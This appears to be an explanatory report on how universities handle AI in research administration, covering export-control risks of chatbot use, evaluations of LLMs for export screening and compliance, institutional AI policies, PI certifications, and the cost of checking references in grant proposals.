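If the server is abroad, sending controlled text to it can be an export even if nobody reads it. Mondaq's *Submitting a Voluntary Disclosure to Directorate of Defense Trade Controls* warns that uploading technical data to a cloud server could count as an ITAR export. A provider headquartered in California may process requests in another country, and the user usually can't tell. Sending technical data to a US person within the United States is not an export, according to eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. A US company that runs its service entirely on US servers is therefore a safer choice, but it may employ foreign engineers or use foreign contractors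 to review conversations for abuse.

The EAR and ITAR differ somewhat on staff access. Under the EAR, a release occurs only if someone actually reveals controlled technology, according to Torres Trade Law's *End-to-End Encryption and a New Understanding of Technology and Software Export Controls*. No release occurs if a foreign engineer could have opened a conversation but never did. However, BIS also requires authorization for causing a release, such as by handing over a password. The ITAR definition extends to using a password or key to enable a foreign person to reach unencrypted technical data, so a university is less able to rely on the argument that nobody looked at the data.

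Both regimes make an exception for encrypted data. The State Department explained in the Federal Register (2019) that sending or storing unclassified technical data through foreign infrastructure is not an export if end-to-end encryption properly secures it, and BIS has a similar rule. But the exception requires that no third party receive the means of decryption, according to FindLaw's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. An ordinary chatbot can't meet this condition because the browser's encryption protects the text only on its way to the provider, which has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

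Even if the provider counts as the intended recipient and not a third party, under ITAR it must be a US person in the United States or have authorization, so the university still has to know where the service runs and who works on it.

The longer a provider keeps a prompt, the more chances an employee or a hacker has to read it, though retention doesn't turn the prompt into an export. The risk from training is harder to assess. If a model memorized a controlled passage and reproduced it for a user in another country, the technology would have reached a foreign person. This is unlikely for a single document, but the PI couldn't rule it out or undo it. A contract that forbids training and limits storage reduces both risks, but it doesn't determine where the provider processes the text.

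### What regulators have addressed

Neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have published guidance on controlled data in chatbot prompts, so universities have to apply rules written for email and cloud storage. Both agencies could help by stating whether processing by a US provider, with no human access, counts as a release.

Regulators have instead concentrated on who may obtain advanced AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a January 2025 framework placed export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced that framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule that restricts foreign companies' remote use of powerful chips.

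On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models, which researchers use, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public, so the restriction evidently didn't last in that form. But a laboratory can no longer assume that its foreign members may use the same AI system as their colleagues.

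### Confidential material that export law does not cover

Unlike a reviewer, who must keep other people's proposals confidential, a PI may share their own unpublished idea with a chatbot, but doing so can be unwise. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* warns that describing a patentable invention to a publicly available AI tool could count as public disclosure. The inventor would then have one year to apply for a US patent and would lose most patent rights abroad. An owner can also lose a trade secret by entering it into a tool whose terms do not promise confidentiality. Proposals often contain a partner company's secrets, which the PI has no right to risk.

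A separate law, HIPAA, covers health records. At Ohio State, a team that wants to send identifiable health information to an outside commercial AI tool needs IRB approval, as well as an IT risk assessment and legal review where applicable. The team must also give participants any disclosures required in the consent form.

### Which tools may hold which data

| University | Ordinary research material | Export-controlled information |
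|---|---|---|
| Ohio State | Approved AI tools for public and internal data; more sensitive data only "when necessary" | No cloud software, including AI agents, without the export control office's approval |
| Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) | Proposals, plans and results are "confidential" and stay out of public AI systems unless university policy authorizes it | "Highly confidential", and also barred from public AI systems without authorization |
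| Stony Brook | General rules on AI are separate from its export control rules | Research security office sets safeguards for each project that needs them |

The Stony Brook entry on controlled information comes from Stony Brook University's *Export-Controlled Information*.

Ohio State has the clearest rule for controlled projects because the office, rather than the PI, analyses the provider's servers and staff before anyone uses the tool. Its rule for other sensitive data is looser, since a busy PI may find almost any use "necessary". UCCS treats even an ordinary proposal as confidential, so a PI there needs an authorized tool to get a chatbot's help with the narrative. Stony Brook's approach can fit the safeguards to the project, but it depends on the PI contacting the office in time.

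Ohio State's rule mentions AI agents, which matters because an agent can open files on its own. A PI might give an agent a project folder and ask it to draft a budget, forgetting that the folder also contains a sponsor's controlled drawings.

Ohio State generally allows models that run entirely on local machines if the machines are secure. It also advises local IT staff to confirm that the model can't search the web or otherwise connect to anything outside the machine. A local model avoids sending data to an outside company, but if a foreign lab member reads its output on a shared computer, that may still count as a deemed export.

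### Example: a controlled annex in a public chatbot

Suppose a PI joins a defence-funded project to map dry soil with a thermal camera on a drone. The manufacturer sends a 12-page technical annex marked "CUI" and "Export Controlled". The PI pastes it into a public chatbot from a personal account and asks for a one-page summary.

When the PI realizes the mistake, they should first stop and call the university's export control office. The PI should not delete the conversation until the office has a secure copy, because the conversation shows exactly what left the university. The PI also should not email the annex or the summary to anyone, since the summary may contain controlled details too.

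The office then checks whether the marking is correct. Companies sometimes mark too much, and details already published are generally not controlled. If the annex is controlled, the office needs its classification, which determines the destinations that require an export licence. The office also asks the chatbot's provider where the text went, who could read it, how long it will be kept and whether it will be used for training.

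| What the university learns | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The text stayed on US servers and no foreign person had access | Probably no export, but probably a breach of the CUI rules |
| A foreign employee in the United States read it | A deemed export, and a violation if it needed a licence |
| A server abroad processed it | An export even if nobody read it, and a violation if it needed a licence |
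| The provider won't answer | The university can't rule out a violation |

The last outcome is quite likely, because the university has no contract covering the PI's personal account.

Defence contracts commonly require a report within 72 hours of discovering a cyber incident, so the university may have to decide whether the disclosure qualifies before the provider answers. It should also keep its own record and then ask the provider to delete the text.

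The university must then decide whether to report itself to the export regulator. For a significant violation of the EAR, BIS asks for a first notice as soon as possible, followed by a thorough review. Minor violations can go into a quarterly report, but anyone who is unsure should follow the procedure for significant ones. Under ITAR, the State Department strongly encourages voluntary disclosure, according to Mondaq. The Southern Illinois University System's *Handling Export Violations and Taking Corrective Actions* lets its export control director disclose a violation early, while the internal review continues, if a campus chancellor, the medical school's dean or the president approves.

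Reading the 12 pages would have taken less than an hour. The PI's good intentions help less here than in a misconduct case, because the government can impose civil export penalties without proving intent.

### No public case so far

No enforcement case or self-disclosure involving an AI tool appears to be public. This is weak evidence that improper disclosures through AI tools are rare, because universities seldom publicize their reports to regulators and may never discover that someone pasted a paragraph into a personal account.

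An employee responsible for export compliance at the Universities Space Research Association unlawfully sent controlled aviation software to Beihang University in China. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the association, which had disclosed the violation, according to O'Melveny's *DOJ Declines Prosecution of Company Following Voluntary Self-Disclosure and Cooperation* (2025). The case did not involve AI, but a university that learns controlled data was entered into a chatbot has a similar reason to disclose it.

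### Can AI tell what is controlled?

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, by Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, is the most relevant test of LLMs on university research, though it used only 50 project descriptions from a UK funder. A compliance officer at the University of Liverpool labelled them, and the team asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether export controls applied. The published percentages imply that the scores cover 43 projects, 16 of them controlled, which would leave out seven that the officer found ambiguous. The counts in the last two rows of the table are calculated from those percentages.

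| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, open question | 73% | 70% |
| Accuracy, step-by-step questions | 86% | 84% |
| Controlled projects found, step by step | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Other projects wrongly flagged, step by step | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Giving the models the UK's control list barely changed their accuracy, but a prompt that followed the university's own procedure improved it. The prompt had the models check in turn whether anything would leave the country, whether anyone might put it to military use, whether US controls applied, whether the item was on the UK list or a partner was under sanctions, and whether an exemption applied.

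These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team refined the prompt after an expert had reviewed the models' answers, apparently on the same projects. Even if the scores are accurate, a university that used GPT-4o to screen 1,000 projects, 50 of them controlled, would miss about six of the controlled projects and wrongly flag about 140 others. The prompt also wouldn't suit a US university, because it ends the check if nothing leaves the country and so would overlook every deemed export.

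The models' answers also depended on a project's partners. Both models had cleared an Oxford project, but they changed their answer to "controlled" when Alotaibi and colleagues added King Saud University in Saudi Arabia as a partner. Neither model changed its answer when the added partner was the University of Amsterdam instead. Alotaibi and colleagues call this bias, and the models did reclassify the technology itself, even though its classification doesn't depend on a partner's nationality. But the destination can affect whether an export needs a licence, so an officer might also have looked more closely at the Saudi version.

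Newer models may do much better, but the evidence is thin. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a tool for looking up federal regulations and asked it to find the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) for each of a few items. An ECCN is the five-character code for an entry on the Commerce Department's control list. According to IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the model identified an Nvidia AI board from a picture alone and a controlled chipmaking machine from its name, but it sometimes relied on hints in the question. IAPS describes the results as promising but not as a benchmark, and wants tests with real datasheets and unusual items. No published test is adequate for deciding how far a US university can rely on an LLM for export classification.

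IAPS also argues that AI classification saves no labour if a human has to review it, because checking an answer takes as much effort as finding it. This seems too strong. Finding the few entries that might apply is part of the work, and a tool that lists them with their technical thresholds could shorten it. *Assisted Export Control Compliance*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes a tool that proposes candidate ECCNs to a specialist, but gives no accuracy figures. The specialist would also have to watch for entries the tool had left out.

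### Screening partners and sorting cases

Universities also check partners and visitors against government lists of restricted parties. Older software compares spellings and produces many false matches. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested LLMs on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. The LLMs produced 92% fewer false matches than the best older method and found 11% more of the true ones. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, but still fast enough for a university that screens a few thousand names a year.

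The test left out much of what makes university screening hard. It covered only organizations in ten mostly English-speaking or western European countries. Allen and Hatfield excluded personal names because the US sanctions lists contain many spellings of names from other scripts. A research office faces the same difficulty when it checks a visiting scholar from China or Iran.

Sellers report better results. In *Case Study*, Ansel describes his company's pilot on more than 62,000 possible matches, with 99% accuracy and human confirmation in fewer than 1% of cases. That accuracy figure doesn't show how many real matches the system dismissed, which is what a university most needs to know. If one possible match in 1,000 were genuine, a program that dismissed all of them would be 99.9% accurate.

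Okayama University in Japan uses AI at an earlier stage, to decide which cases need the most attention. Its export control office has six people, only one of them full-time, and received 2,337 check sheets in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Running University Export Control With Six People* (Hamamoto, 2026). Hamamoto works for the company that makes the AI tool. The university wants software to sort cases by uniform rules, so that staff can examine the risky ones closely and the rest lightly. This is sensible, because staff who review many routine conference trips probably give each one little attention anyway. The main danger is that the software will classify a risky case as routine, so the office should regularly check a random sample of the routine cases in full.

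### Control plans

A university that takes on controlled work often has to write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the information, where the team will keep it and how the team will keep others out. Ohio State requires one for every export-controlled project. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well LLMs write these plans, but an LLM could make the same kind of error in them as in a data management plan. It might write, "Only authorized US persons will have access to the laboratory", when two foreign students have desks there. The export control officer could find the error only by visiting the room or asking who works in it.

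## How universities check what they submit

A research office could find a false sentence about laboratory access by asking who works in the lab, but it seldom has time. The University of Pittsburgh's *OSP Proposal Review* lists what its research office checks before submitting a proposal. Staff check whether the proposal follows the funder's instructions and uses the right forms, whether each cost is allowable, and whether the investigators have completed their conflict-of-interest disclosures. The list doesn't include the references, the science or whether any promises are true. The department is responsible for everything else, including the arithmetic in the budget.

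This division of work existed before ChatGPT. Universities have mostly responded to AI by telling PIs what is expected of them, and have added few checks of their own.

### Guidance, approved tools and training

The easiest response is to pass on what funders want. The University of Maine told its researchers about NIH's announcements on AI in August 2024, July 2025 and June 2026. The University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus publishes guidance for each funder that is almost identical to that of the much larger Boulder campus. Colorado College's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI in Research Grant Applications* treats applications as extensions of scholarly work and tells applicants to verify any AI output. Wake Forest University's *Responsible Use of AI in Research and Grant Applications* tells researchers more bluntly, "You own the errors."

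Advice like this works only if PIs read and follow it, and it can become stricter as people pass it on. *Use of Generative AI in Research Proposals* (Chorover, 2026), an email from an associate dean at the University of Arizona, refers to NSF's "requirement" to disclose AI use, although NSF only encourages disclosure. The university created a guidance page because several researchers had asked about an earlier message on the subject.

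Ohio State University comes closer to having its own rule. It calls undisclosed use of AI to write grant documents "not an acceptable practice", but accepts that this usually isn't plagiarism, so it refers allegations to the funder or the researcher's college. Referring a case to NSF would probably achieve little, because NSF has made disclosure voluntary. A PI could therefore comply with NSF's policy, breach the university's guidelines and face no consequences unless the college acted.

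Universities also vet AI tools. Ohio State keeps a directory of approved tools, and staff at its medical centre must consult their own IT department because the centre has different security requirements. UC San Diego reviews which generative AI tools people may use with university data. Colorado School of Mines' *AI and Proposal Development* recommends tools that require a university login or licence, because public tools may store or reuse what a PI types. Approving tools protects confidential text but does little for accuracy, since an approved chatbot can still invent references.

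Some universities also train people to check what AI produces. In UC San Diego's self-paced course, people try a task on fictional files and learn to check the results. In *Emerging Role of AI*, a podcast, Lisa Wilson describes Emory University's training in writing prompts for its 600 research administrators.

Records of AI use mostly stay with the researcher. The University of Arizona tells its researchers to keep their chat logs. These may help in a later investigation, but the officer who signs the proposal wouldn't normally see them.

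### What UCSF asks PIs to certify

During its internal approval process, UCSF requires a PI to certify that the final NIH application is "my own original ideas and is not substantially developed by AI", and that no section is substantially developed by AI.

The signed certification makes the PI answer for how the team wrote the text, which the office can't find out. It also makes the PI confirm in writing that the ideas are original, which NIH only assumes. A UCSF PI who signs it after letting AI write the aims has also made a false statement to their employer, which the university could punish without having to decide whether it was research misconduct.

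UCSF's statement on AI is hard to sign accurately. Most NIH applications contain ideas from several people, so few are literally "my own". The PI may also not know that a co-investigator had a chatbot draft the statistics section. The ordinary certification that PIs sign elsewhere includes a qualifier that UCSF's statement lacks. According to UC Davis' *Responsibilities*, a PI there certifies that the information in the proposal is true, complete and accurate "to the best of my knowledge".

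The two certifications also cover different problems. The Davis wording covers invented references, whatever their source, because they make a proposal inaccurate. At UCSF, a PI who wrote every section could truthfully sign the sentence on AI even if the proposal contained three references invented by a chatbot and promised storage that the library had never agreed to provide. UCSF's PIs presumably also sign an ordinary certification, which matters more for errors of this kind.

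The university keeps most of the financial risk. NIH pays the grant to UCSF, so UCSF would bear any costs that NIH disallowed and would have to deal with any allegation of misconduct. Its representative still signs the application. In an undated service agreement, UCSF makes research office staff responsible for "timely, compliant and accurate submissions" and says the university signs after the PI certifies. The PI's certification is good evidence that the office acted in good faith, but it would be much weaker evidence if staff had noticed a reference that didn't exist and signed anyway.

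A more useful form would ask which AI tools the team used, which sections they used them for, and who looked up the references. A PI could answer without guessing what NIH means by "substantially", and the office would know where to look for errors.

### How research offices use AI themselves

Research offices have mostly used AI to answer questions about their own procedures. *Advancing Research Administration with AI* (Wilson, Konsynski and Yisrael, 2025) describes ORAgpt, a chatbot that a team at Emory built on GPT-3.5 in six weeks in 2023. New staff had complained of waiting hours or even days for colleagues to answer questions. Some of the office's written procedures that the chatbot drew on were out of date, so it gave outdated answers and some users thought it was inaccurate. Emory had more than 90 procedures to revise, and outside quotes for the work started at $50,000 each.

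In *Reflections on AI Implementation in Research Administration*, Hedquist, Castillon and colleagues (2025) report that Arizona State University gave ChatGPT Enterprise licences to 19 research administrators, and that the team built 12 custom chatbots in four months. One completes checklists for NSF funding calls, and another directs researchers to the right IRB form. The chatbot for the grants system left out vital information because of a gap in the office's own guides. The evidence consists mainly of staff reflections, and the licences were temporary.

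A team in Cambridge tested ChatGPT Business, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and NotebookLM on questions about funders' rules, such as who is eligible for a call. ai@cam's *Answers at your fingertips* (2026) reports that the tools answered much faster than staff searching by hand, and about as reliably, but it gives no error rates. The team hopes to reduce workloads by at least 20%.

Vandalizer, an AI tool from the University of Idaho's AI4RA project, reads subaward agreements, under which one institution passes part of a grant to another. It extracts amounts, deadlines, reporting requirements and rules on prior approval into a single summary, and compares amounts in at least two places in the document. The developers aimed for 100% accuracy on amounts, dates and contact details, but still tell staff to review the output.

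Checking AI output requires experience. SRAI's *AI Applications in Research Administration Operations* (2026) suggests using AI to summarize awards and spot problematic contract terms, but notes that a beginner can't easily tell whether the answer is right. Using AI may also keep beginners from gaining that experience, because it is currently best at the tasks junior staff learn from. Research administrators raised this worry at two workshops that Ithaka S+R organized with Chapman University and Montclair State University in late 2025.

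The workshops were about AI at emerging research institutions, the roughly 2,600 US colleges and universities that win a disproportionately small share of federal research money. The two workshops had 31 and 32 participants, each group drawn from 13 institutions. In its 2026 brief, Ithaka S+R concludes that the return on investment in AI tools is unclear. Staff most often used the tools to flag risky items for a person to examine, such as proposals that would need an ethics review or new facilities, contracts with awkward clauses, and expenses that might break a funder's rules. They still reviewed these documents line by line, so the flags may have made the review more thorough but no quicker.

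A group of 63 people can't show how common any practice is. But people who attend a workshop on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, which makes the finding about returns somewhat more convincing. The workshops took place a year ago, and the tools have improved since.

### The few trials with numbers

In *GrantCheck*, Shi, Oztekin and colleagues measured errors in a tool built at UMass Chan Medical School. It looks for words that recent US policies discourage in grant applications, such as some terms about diversity, gender identity and climate change. The tool searches a document for 238 listed terms, asks an LLM to suggest alternatives, and then checks that the suggestions don't contain listed terms. Every term it flagged was a correct match, but it found only 73% of the terms present.

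General-purpose LLMs given the whole document did worse than GrantCheck, which scored 0.84 on a combined measure where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72, GPT-4o 0.43 and Llama 3.1 0.27. GrantCheck uses a version of Llama 3.1 to suggest wording, so its advantage came from the ordinary word search. An office whose rule amounts to a list of terms should probably search for those terms first and use an LLM only for what remains. The test covered only five documents, some of them published articles full of discouraged terms, and current LLMs would very likely score higher. Replacing discouraged words may also make a proposal describe the research less accurately, so the PI has to check the changes.

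*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports a larger trial from the funders' side, in which an LLM made about 7,000 checks on 200 applications, or roughly 35 each. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human intervention, because the result was either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. That would leave about eight per application for staff. But staff don't know in advance which results are correct, so they can skip the 76% only if the software reliably identifies those checks.

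According to UC San Diego's *Contract Review*, AI cut the average review of confidentiality agreements and contract terms in the university's purchasing department from 120 minutes to 11. The software compares each clause with the university's approved positions and marks suggested changes, and a person decides. At the Ithaka S+R workshop, the university reported saving roughly 70% of the time spent drafting changes to confidentiality agreements. Neither figure measures how many bad clauses the software missed, which matters at least as much as the time saved.

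In a master's project, *Advancing Research Administration Through Generative AI*, Warden (2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot with human-prepared answers on funding calls, award terms, closeout requirements and budgets. Warden found that how the user wrote the prompt mattered more than which tool they chose. No published trial appears to have tested whether a research office can catch invented references or false commitments in its own proposals.

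### How far the office should go

One argument for checking everything before signature is that the authorized representative certifies the proposal's statements as accurate, and it is strange to certify 60 references that nobody in the research office has looked at. The office is also often the only place where somebody has the whole file. A PI who skimmed the draft won't notice that the data plan contradicts the human subjects section, and reviewers seldom look up references, so the office's check may be the only one.

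Research offices don't have the staff or the expertise to check the content of what PIs submit. More staff would be hard to pay for, because the federal government has capped what universities can recover for administration since 1991, according to the University of Idaho. PIs might also take less care if they knew that somebody else would check. Colorado School of Mines seems to want to prevent this when it tells PIs that responsibility for the content "does not shift to the tool or to support staff".

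Who should check a statement depends on what it says. The office can reasonably check that each cited paper exists, especially with software, while the PI, who knows the field, should judge whether it supports the claim. When a promise depends on a third person, such as a librarian or a counsellor, the best way to confirm it is to ask that person, and the office is well placed to make sure somebody has asked.

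In *Output we can trust*, a University of Idaho workshop on AI in research administration, Robison argues that "Human verification of every record doesn't scale". Robison proposes that offices check samples, trace each extracted value to its source, and run the same extraction at least three times, sending a person only the items on which the runs disagree. This is a sensible way to find random errors, but it wouldn't have helped at Emory, because a chatbot that reads an outdated procedure three times will probably give the same outdated answer each time.

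### What checking 1,000 proposals would cost

Suppose an office submits 1,000 proposals a year with 60 references each, and 60 of the 60,000 references don't exist. Suppose also that each proposal contains five promises that depend on someone outside the team, and that an hour of staff time costs $50. The software row uses the error rates that CiteAnchor's developers reported for their reference checker, and leaves out the software's price.

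| Check | Time assumed | Hours a year | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every reference by hand | 2 minutes each | 2,000 | $100,000 |
| Read enough of every source to judge the claim | 10 minutes each | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| Let software look up every reference and follow up its flags | 3 minutes for each of about 1,170 flags | About 60 | $3,000 |
| Ask the person each outside promise depends on | 10 minutes each | About 830 | $42,000 |

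If a full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, looking up the references by hand would take slightly more than one employee, and reading the sources would take about six. The software would miss about 11 of the 60 invented references.

Yearly totals understate how hard it is to check references by hand, because many proposals can be due at once. If 100 of the proposals are due in the same week, looking up their references takes 200 hours, a full week's work for five people. Following up the software's flags takes about six hours. Pittsburgh's office sets its own deadline of four business days, which leaves little time for a slow check. Offices can also ask for earlier notice. According to UCSF's *PI Proposal Notification Quick Guide* (2026), PIs must now enter upcoming proposals in a central form instead of emailing their usual contact, partly to give the office enough time to review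 them properly.

Checking by hand looks even worse if few proposals contain a fake reference. Science News Explores' *Don’t trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn* reports an analysis that found fake references in at least 65 of 4,000 scholarly publications from 2025. At that rate, about 16 of the 1,000 proposals would have a fake reference. Looking up references by hand would then cost the office about $6,000 for each faulty proposal it found, compared with a little over $200 with the software. Fake references may well be more common in proposals than in published papers, because no journal editor has read the proposals, but the rate would have to be far higher to justify checking by hand.

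An office could instead look up the references in 50 randomly chosen proposals, which would take 100 hours. If 16 of the 1,000 proposals contained a fake reference, the sample would miss all of them 44% of the time. The audit would therefore catch very few errors before submission, but it might make PIs more careful, and over several years it would let the university estimate its own error rate.

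Checking the promises takes more staff time than checking references with software, because someone has to talk to people. The office could save time by waiting until a funder offers an award. At NSF's success rate of about one in five, the 830 hours would fall to about 160. But NSF would already have the data management plan, so the university would have to ask to change it. The office could check only the expensive promises before submission, such as storing 40 terabytes for ten years.

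### Large and small institutions

Cambridge's engineering department submits more than 600 applications a year with four research coordinators. If each application has 60 references, looking them all up by hand would take each coordinator 300 hours a year. That is probably more than the time they can already spend looking for answers to grant queries, which is about five hours a week. UCSF's service agreement assigns each department a team of six or seven coordinators, one or two associates and a manager, who can consult specialists in risk, law and budgets. Even a team that size would struggle to read the sources for every proposal.

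Under the same assumptions, staff at a college that submits 50 proposals a year would need 100 hours to look up every reference by hand and about three with software. The college's difficulty is setup, because choosing a tool, reviewing its security and learning to use it take about as long for 50 proposals as for 1,000. Speakers at the Montclair workshop said that the tool is often the cheapest part and that the expertise to use it responsibly costs more.

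Two universities at the Chapman workshop organize this work differently. UC San Diego has its own AI platform and a committee that weighs the impact and financial return of administrative projects, and it is developing a process to identify proposals that need special facilities or an ethics review. Southern Utah University relies on a few individuals, whose projects include a report that automatically flags risky spending. The university has been able to experiment quickly, but losing a key member of the group could disrupt the work.

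Universities could lower their fixed costs by sharing tools. UC San Diego offers its platform, TritonGPT, to other institutions as a paid service, and the University of Idaho is developing Vandalizer as open-source software with NSF funding. A shared reference checker would probably help small colleges more than either of these, because it would work without information about local procedures.

Small institutions may find it easier to check the promises in their proposals. A grants officer who handles 50 proposals a year may know most of the principal investigators and can ask one in person whether the project really has the counsellor its proposal promises. At a large university, the same question might pass through a department administrator, a coordinator and a web form, and might not be answered before the deadline.
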